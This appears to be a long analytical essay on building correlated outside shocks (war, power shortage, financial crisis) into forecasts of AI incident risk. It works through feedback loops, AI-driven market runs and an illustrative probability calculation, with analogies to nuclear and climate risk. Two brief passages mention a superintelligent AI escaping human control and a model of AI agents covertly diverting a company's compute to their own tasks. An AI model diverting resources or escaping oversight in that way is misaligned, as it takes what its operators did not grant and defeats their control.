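Together, the two accounts describe a loop. Competition over AI raises tension, which makes war more likely, and war or the fear of it encourages governments to deploy AI with fewer checks. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much tension each round adds compared with the one before. Suppose a 10% rise in tension increased competition enough to raise tension by another 5%, and each later rise were half the size of the previous one. The total rise would level off at about 20%. If each rise were as large as the previous one, tension would keep climbing.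 Nobody has estimated which case is closer to reality.

### Damage that builds up slowly

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. An accumulative one begins with smaller harms that weaken institutions over years, until an event that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

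Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a fictional scenario set in 2040. By then, fake images have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has removed almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and insecure household devices have given criminals a way into national networks. When an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries too busy with their own emergencies fail to help each other. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

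In the story, the trigger comes from AI, but the reasoning works equally well with an outside trigger. Kasirzadeh says a weakened system is especially likely to collapse when external events put more stress on it, so an oil shock or a war could replace the cyberattack.

Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and their co-authors describe linked crises in a similar way. In their model, a crisis requires both slow pressures (stresses) that weaken a system and a fast event (the trigger) that then hits it. They compare the system to a ball in a bowl. Stress makes the bowl shallower, so a smaller push knocks the ball out. Crises can share causes or trigger one another, as described earlier, and they can also form loops. For example, a pandemic can overload hospitals, and the overloaded hospitals can make the pandemic worse.

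Minab fits this model well. The old record and the missing staff were stresses, and the war was the trigger. The same war would probably not have led to that strike if someone had updated the record. The model therefore implies that reducing the stresses in advance may be easier than preventing the war. But its categories are so broad that it will fit most disasters after the fact, so its fit with Minab does not test it.

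### Few measured effects

The main objection to all these accounts is that they describe how crises could make AI more dangerous, but not by how much. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their paper a first step and give no probabilities. Homer-Dixon and colleagues say that today's crises are certainly connected, but that it is unclear exactly how.

Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that the accumulative account is too complex to use for prediction, by arguing that complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies work and shows where to look for warning signs. That is a fair defense of monitoring, but it does not help forecasters much. The paper does not specify how much damage would be too much, and without such a threshold almost any amount of harm is compatible with the theory.

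Another objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future for good. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that shocks now spread fast, but it also shows that a connected world can recover from one, which is what matters in judging whether a collapse would be irreversible.

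COVID-19 and Minab each show what happened to AI in a single emergency. Several emergencies were under way at once by the autumn of 2026, but nobody has compared AI accidents in that period with those in calmer times. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because AI systems improved and spread so much during 2026 that the number of accidents would probably have risen even without the crises.

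### When AI causes or spreads the shock

In finance, AI can help start a crisis or make one worse, so the assumption so far that crises come from outside AI fails there. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model investors who choose whether to stay in a market or run. A crisis happens if the share who run exceeds the market's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing.

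An investor who has no idea how many others will run can treat every share of them, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. At a resilience of 0.3, the chance of no crisis is then 30%. Staying is worthwhile only if that chance times b exceeds c, so investors run whenever resilience is below c/b.

AI changes this in three ways. It reads the market more accurately, which doesn't move the threshold but makes behavior more uniform: there are fewer needless exits above it, and nearly everyone runs below it. Because AI systems learn from similar data, they may also react to the same public signal at once, which can start a run that nobody planned. Finally, AI is faster. If humans who try to run succeed only with probability p, AI always succeeds, and AI makes up a share μ of investors, the threshold becomes:

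(c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The table applies the formula to invented numbers, with c/b at 0.4 and humans getting out half the time. Resilience starts at 0.45, and each outside shock lowers it by 0.1.

| Share of investors using AI | Crisis begins when resilience is below | After one shock (0.35) | After two shocks (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | No crisis | No crisis |
| Half | 0.30 | No crisis | Crisis |
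| All | 0.40 | Crisis | Crisis |

In this example, a market that is half AI survives either shock alone but not both together, while an all-human market survives the combination. The result depends on AI getting out faster than humans. If humans could get out as reliably as AI, the threshold would be 0.4 regardless of the share of AI, and AI would add no danger in this way.

Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to be least reliable when people need it most. Firms come to trust it on routine decisions, then rely on it in a crisis that may look nothing like its training data. But they conclude that AI can either steady or destabilize markets, depending on the size of the shock and how well the authorities have prepared. They recommend that central banks build their own AI systems and set up emergency lending that starts automatically, since a crisis that once took days could unfold in minutes.

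Turning the AI off is not an easy remedy. Exchanges can pause trading during a crash, but Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, points out that a firm may depend on its AI to function. Shutting it down could cause more disruption than leaving it on.

Experiments support part of this account. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven leading AI models in simulated financial games, running each game five times per model. All the investors in a game used the same model, nobody told them to cause trouble, and cooperation would have led to success every time.

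| Game | AI investors | What counts as failure | Games that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 15 depositors | Withdrawals bring down the bank | 77% |
| Renewing a company's debt | 8 lenders | The borrower defaults | 83% |
| Crowdfunding | 15 backers | The project doesn't raise enough to start | 23% |

Crowdfunding failed less often because a backer who hesitates does no immediate damage, whereas each withdrawal from a bank forces it to sell assets cheaply and gives other depositors more reason to leave. When depositors could form a coalition and promise to stay, the failure rate for bank runs fell to 26%. The promises worked best when many agents made them early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

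The experiment shows that a group of capable AI systems can cause a crisis even if each is only protecting itself. The 77% is not a forecast for real banks, because Fu and colleagues deliberately set the games near the point where they could go either way. It also doesn't show that AI is worse than people, who can start bank runs too. In March 2023, depositors asked Silicon Valley Bank for more than $40 billion in a single day.

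A model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Bank for International Settlements economist Pinter, suggests that the danger is small for now. In the model, AI agents divert some of a company's computing power to tasks of their own. As they divert more, the remaining useful compute becomes more valuable, and this price signal holds them back. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone. That risk reduces the return on honest work more than the reward for diversion, so the restraint weakens. With plausible values, the model shows low diversion and little amplification. Pinter got those values by asking leading AI models for them, so they are closer to an expert survey than to a measurement.

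If AI can change the size of a financial crisis, a forecaster can't treat the whole crisis as an outside shock. A war may start the panic, while AI trading determines how far prices fall. The share sell-off of autumn 2026 also had mixed causes. Forecasters may count the same event twice if they add the chance of a financial crisis to a separate chance of an AI-driven market failure, or miss it if they leave both to economists.

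## How can correlated crises be built into a forecast of AI risk?

A forecaster can estimate the chance of an AI harm separately for years with and without outside shocks, then weight each estimate by how likely that kind of year is. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Define a harm that someone can measure, and a date.
2. Choose a few outside shocks that could change the chance of that harm.
3. Estimate how likely each combination of shocks is.
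4. Estimate the chance of the harm in each combination.
5. Multiply the two figures for each combination and add up the results.
6. Vary the least certain inputs to see how far the total moves.
7. Write down early signs that would change the forecast, and set a date for revising it.

The example below applies these steps to the risk of a serious AI incident in 2027. All its probabilities are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates.

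### Defining the harm

"A serious AI incident" is too vague to forecast, because two people could look back on the same year and disagree about whether one had happened. Some laws offer thresholds. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, California's SB 53 covers risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method meant to produce claims of a similar form, such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damage. The steps go from defining risk scenarios to adding up the results, but none is specifically about outside shocks.

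In the example, an incident is a single event in 2027 that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and that would probably not have happened without an AI system's error or misuse. The last condition is the hardest to judge. The Minab school strike killed far more than 50 people, but nine months later AI's role was still disputed. The forecaster should therefore name who will decide, such as a panel of three experts, and give them enough time, perhaps until the end of 2028. The forecaster should also specify whether military strikes count. If they do, a war would raise the chance of an incident simply by increasing the number of strikes.

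### Choosing the shocks

The example uses the three shocks from the first section: a war that disrupts chip supplies, a power shortage and a financial crisis. Three shocks have eight possible combinations, and each extra shock would double that number. Jackson and colleagues also see the growing number of links between inputs as a reason to keep models small. They report that most current models of AI risk assume the inputs are independent, an assumption they say is rarely justified. But they warn that adding links can require new inputs so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

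A shock already under way belongs in the baseline. In December 2026 the war on Iran is a known condition, so a forecaster would count only a new war or a sharp escalation as a shock.

Some evidence suggests that outside conditions help to predict harmful incidents. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (Fesenko, Harel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on more than 15,700 past cyber incidents to forecast whether an organization will suffer one within a set period, usually 30 days. The system's score is how often it ranked an organization that later had an incident above one that did not, so guessing would score 50%.

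| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| News articles and podcasts | 71.4% |
| Technical weaknesses in the organization's network | 77.5% |
| Both | 81.3% |

Adding the news improved the best technical forecast by about four points. Some of the news was about the organization itself or its industry, so the gain doesn't all come from world events. Fesenko and colleagues stress that they found correlations, not causes, and most of these incidents had nothing to do with AI.

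### Estimating the combinations

The calm-and-stressed world described earlier gives a 75.45% chance of no shock in 2027, 19.65% of exactly one, and 4.9% of two or more. If the shocks were independent, the figures would be 72.9%, 24.3% and 2.8%. The calm-and-stressed version needs three inputs: the share of stressed years, the chance of any given shock in a calm year, and the chance in a stressed year. Estimating the probability of every combination of shocks directly would take seven inputs.

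Past records provide a useful but weak check on such figures. Delannoy, Nyström and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, report that different types of shock, such as floods, conflicts and disease outbreaks, increasingly struck the same country in the same year, especially between 1970 and 2000. But shocks also became more numerous over time, which would make them coincide more often by chance alone. To show that the link between shocks grew stronger, a researcher would have to compare the number of coincidences with the number expected if shocks were independent.

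### Estimating the harm in each combination

Suppose the forecaster gives an incident a 2% chance in a year with no shock, 4% in a year with one, and 15% in a year with two or more. Sorting the eight combinations of shocks into these three groups doesn't change the overall chance of an incident, as long as each group's figure is an average weighted by how likely each combination is. For example, the chance might be 6% in a year with only a war, 4% with only a power shortage, and 2% with only a financial crisis, if a lack of money slowed the use of AI. The average is 4% because each shock is equally likely to be the only one.

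The 15% chance with two shocks needs the most justification. One shock adds two percentage points to the baseline, so two shocks would give 6% if their effects simply added up. To reach 15%, the forecaster must believe that shocks compound, for instance because the first uses up the spare capacity needed for the second. *Compound climate events transform electrical power shortfall risk in the Pacific Northwest* simulated summer 2035 and found that higher demand and low water at hydroelectric dams together caused about twice as many extra power shortfalls as the sum of their separate effects. If AI incidents compounded that strongly, the chance with two shocks would be about 10%. A power grid is a poor model of AI, but the comparison shows that 15% is a strong assumption.

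Two structured methods may help forecasters estimate how governments and AI companies would behave if a power shortage struck during a war. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviews experiments in which people acted out the roles of the parties to a conflict. Their decisions predicted the real outcomes with 47% less error than game theory experts did. In another study, asking a varied group of experts to propose and discuss similar past cases reduced error by as much as 54% compared with unaided judgment.

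### Adding up

The table gives the expected number of years with an incident in 100,000 imagined versions of 2027.

| Shocks in the year | Chance of an incident | Incidents if shocks are linked | Incidents if shocks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1,509 | 1,458 |
| One | 4% | 786 | 972 |
| Two or more | 15% | 735 | 420 |
| Total | | 3,030 | 2,850 |

The chance of an incident is therefore about 3.0% if the shocks are linked and 2.85% if they are independent. A forecaster who ignored shocks would estimate 2%. Most of the increase comes from including the shocks, and the link between them adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

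Linking the shocks changes which years carry the risk more than it changes the total. Years with two or more shocks account for 24% of the risk if the shocks are linked, compared with 15% if they are independent. The link changes the total only because the harms compound. If each shock added a fixed two percentage points, the total would be 2.6% with or without the link.

### Varying the weakest inputs

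The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value in the example | Range tried | Total chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident with no shock | 2% | 1% to 4% | 2.3% to 4.5% |
| Chance with one shock | 4% | 2% to 8% | 2.6% to 3.8% |
| Chance with two or more shocks | 15% | 5% to 40% | 2.5% to 4.3% |
| Share of years that are stressed | 20% | 10% to 40% | 2.7% to 3.7% |
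| Link between shocks | Calm and stressed years | Independent to always together | 2.9% to 3.3% |

Someone who wants only the total should spend most of their time estimating the first input, the chance of an incident in an ordinary year, because three-quarters of years are ordinary.

The chance with two or more shocks has the widest range because there is almost no evidence about it. If that chance is 40%, the total risk is 4.3% with linked shocks and 3.6% with independent ones, so the link now adds 0.7 percentage points. Years with several shocks then account for 46% of the risk.

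The inputs could also all be wrong in the same direction. Using the lowest value for each of the three incident chances gives a total of 1.4%, and using the highest gives 6.6%. A forecaster should therefore publish something like "about 3%, and probably between 1% and 7%". The difference between 3.0% and 2.85% is negligible compared with that range.

### Early signs and revision

The 3.0% is a weighted average of two cases, a 2.4% chance of an incident if 2027 is calm and a 5.7% chance if it is stressed. Signs of stress are therefore worth watching for before any shock arrives. They might include low gas stocks or higher interest rates on data center loans.

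| What the forecaster learns | Chance of an incident if shocks are linked | If shocks are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3.0% | 2.85% |
| Signs that raise the chance of a stressed year to 50% | 4.0% | 2.85% |
| A war has disrupted chip supplies | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| A war has disrupted chip supplies and a financial crisis has begun | 15% | 15% |

The figure in the third row is higher than the 4% for a single shock because other shocks may still follow. If the shocks are linked, news of the war raises the chance of at least one of the other two striking that year from 18% to 34.5%. If a government works out these figures beforehand, it won't have to do so in the middle of a war.

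The forecast also needs a fixed revision date, in case no shock occurs. Jackson and colleagues note that most AI risk models describe a single moment, while attackers, defenders and AI systems keep changing. Revising the forecast once a year is probably not enough. The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed greatly in less than three months in 2026, and the chance of an incident in an ordinary year could change just as quickly when developers release new models.

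### When the extra work pays

The extra steps are hard to justify for someone who wants a single number, because adding one percentage point to the 2% would give almost the same total.

Including correlated crises in a forecast is easier to justify for someone preparing for bad cases. Suppose a government could pay $6 million a year for a reserve team to handle AI incidents. The team would save $1 billion if an incident happened during two or more shocks, and nothing otherwise, because existing services could cope. If shocks are linked, such an incident has a 0.735% chance each year, so the team would save an average of $7.35 million a year, more than it costs. If shocks are independent, the average saving is only $4.2 million. A forecast that left out shocks would give no reason to consider the team.

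The link between shocks has much less effect on the benefit of a measure that works in every kind of year. Better testing that halved incidents would prevent 1,515 of them in 100,000 years if shocks are linked, and 1,425 if they are not. More generally, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that forecasters ask conditional questions, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help officials judge whether a particular action would change that chance.

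Flood experts face the same choice between the average and the worst case. *The Cost of Bad Timing*, a study of flood damage to farms, finds that floods rarer than once in 200 years add little to the expected yearly loss, although each one does great damage. Rough estimates of these floods are therefore good enough for setting an insurance premium but not for planning an evacuation.

### Linked failures at nuclear plants

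Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by listing the small failures that could lead to it and combining their probabilities. They have traditionally done this for one reactor at a time, but the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant showed the weakness of that approach. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2021) concludes from the accident that reactors and fuel stores on one site can affect each other, and that simultaneous accidents strain shared equipment and emergency resources.

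The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since estimated the risk for a site with two nearly identical reactors. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, put the frequency of core damage at about once in 8,000 years for one reactor and about once in 77,000 years for both together. If the accidents were independent, both would happen in the same year only about once in 64 million years, so the links between the reactors make a double accident roughly 800 times as likely.

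The links barely change the chance of damage to at least one reactor, which is about 2.4 in 10,000 a year with them and 2.5 without them. In the AI example, too, the link had little effect on the total and a larger effect on the worst cases.

To calculate the risk to both reactors from each chain of failures, the engineers multiplied how often the chain damages one reactor by the share of starting events, such as storms, that strike both, and by the chance that the second reactor fails if the first does. That chance depends on a "coupling factor" between 0 and 1. Suppose a storm cuts off outside power to both reactors and has a 1% chance of damaging either one. With a coupling factor of 0.2, the chance that the second fails if the first does is 0.2 + 0.01 − 0.002, or 20.8%.

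The coupling factors are mostly assumptions. Records contain few cases of linked failure, so the team deliberately chose high, round numbers, using 0.2 for most failures with a shared cause and 1 for many earthquake failures. Earthquakes account for 53% of the risk to both reactors, and in the strongest ones the risk to both equals the risk to one. That result comes largely from the assumed factors, though early calculations suggested that they did not overstate the risk by much. Another NRC report warns that uncertainty about shared causes can lead engineers to overestimate linked failures, which could affect safety decisions.

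Cooper and Kuritzky's team also chose a simplified method over the standard one, partly because the evidence about links was too limited to support more elaborate calculations. They first listed the events that could strike both reactors, and looked for other links only in those cases. A forecaster of AI risk could likewise start by listing the events that could set off several shocks, such as a war over Taiwan, and then give one coupling factor for each shock that might follow.

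The comparison is limited because engineers can inspect a site and list what its reactors share. At this site, they found only three shared physical resources, including the electrical switchyards. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can specify and limit the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can do this for general-purpose AI systems, which people use in open-ended settings.

### Storms, heat and floods

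Climate researchers have more data on linked hazards, because typhoons and heat waves happen often enough to be counted. *Assessing the Risks of Typhoon-Induced Multi-Hazards in South Korea* (Liu and Bensi, 2025) estimates how often a typhoon brings storm surge, wind and rain that all exceed their once-in-ten-years levels. If the three were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 years.

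| City | All three exceed their ten-year levels |
|---|---|
| Wando | Once in 23 years |
| Tongyeong | Once in 28 years |
| Busan | Once in 116 years |

The link is about five times as strong in Wando as in Busan, though both cities are on South Korea's coast. Someone forecasting AI risk should therefore be careful about using a link estimated for another place or period. The results for more extreme storms are less reliable because Liu and Bensi's records begin in 2012. Their estimate that all three hazards exceed their 100-year levels at once in Wando once in 231 years comes mainly from the formula they chose, which assumes that extremes tend to occur together.

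Other studies find the same pattern. *Dependence of drivers affects risks associated with compound events* (2017) shows that summers are both hot and dry much more often than they would be if heat and drought were independent. *Compounding hazards increase flood economic losses across Europe* finds that more than 70% of recorded European floods from 1981 to 2020 involved more than one hazard, as did all of the costliest 1%. The second figure alone is limited evidence, since ten floods picked at random would all involve more than one hazard about 3% of the time. The paper's comparison of regions is stronger evidence, because more complex combinations of hazards went with greater losses even after allowing for flood size and regional vulnerability.

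### Do simple forecasts do better?

A forecaster could reasonably object that more steps mean more chances to be wrong. Green and Armstrong found 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods in 32 papers. In 84% of them, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that measured the difference, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

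The evidence is more mixed from the M competitions, in which contestants forecast large collections of data series, such as monthly economic figures. In the first contest, the two simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller than the complex methods did. The advantage was 27% in the second contest and about 1% in the third. In the fourth, which used 100,000 series, sophisticated methods had a significant advantage, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Combinations of methods did best, while machine learning on its own did worse than standard statistical methods.

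Green and Armstrong call their own estimates crude, and they decided which methods counted as simple. In a related proposal, Armstrong, Green and a colleague said that forecasters should always be conservative. Fildes and Petropoulos (2014) argue in reply, in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, that no simple rule applies automatically without looking at the data.

The evidence counts against the procedure less strongly than it first seems to, because Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. They also count breaking a problem into parts as a way to simplify it. The worked example has six inputs, and a reader can check all of it with a calculator.

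They also say that breaking up a problem helps most when different methods suit different parts, the parts are easier to predict than the whole, and there is reliable information about each part. The example meets the first condition, because specialists in war, energy, finance and AI can each estimate their own part. It fails the last, because nobody has reliable information about AI incidents during several simultaneous crises. Green and Armstrong warn that multiplying uncertain estimates can also multiply their errors.

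No M competition tested forecasts of rare events that coincide. The competitions' results are more useful for estimating the chance of an incident in an ordinary year, where a forecaster should probably start with a simple average of several people's estimates. Green and Armstrong report that elaborate ways of combining forecasts rarely do better. Todd's scoring of AI forecasts also supports simple methods, since extending the recent trend would have been more accurate than Todd's compromise between the old and new trends.

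### Avoiding false precision

Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether more detailed models were worthwhile when data are poor, because detail can give a false sense of accuracy. They suggest using several simple models with different assumptions. Models that disagree about the total may still agree about which measure would help most, which can be enough for a decision.

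In the example, linking the shocks raises the chance of a year with two or more of them from 2.8% to 4.9%, a factor of 1.75. The risk from those years rises by the same factor, whether the chance of an incident in them is 5% or 40%. A government that believes the shocks are linked can therefore give such years more weight without first settling the chance of an incident, which is the hardest input to estimate.

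A forecaster's caution should also depend on what the forecast is for. Jackson and colleagues say that enforcing a safety limit may require a high estimate, while choosing between measures may need only a rough one. In the example, a regulator deciding whether the risk is low enough to allow a new model should use the 6.6% rather than the 3.0%.

The totals are almost impossible to test. If the true chance were 3.0% a year, it would take about 1,300 years of results, on average, to favor that figure over 2% by 20 to 1. Forecasters could test some of the parts sooner by lowering the threshold to $10 million of damage, which AI incidents should reach more often, and comparing years or countries that had a shock with those that did not. If one shock made no difference to these smaller incidents, the 4% and 15% would be hard to defend.
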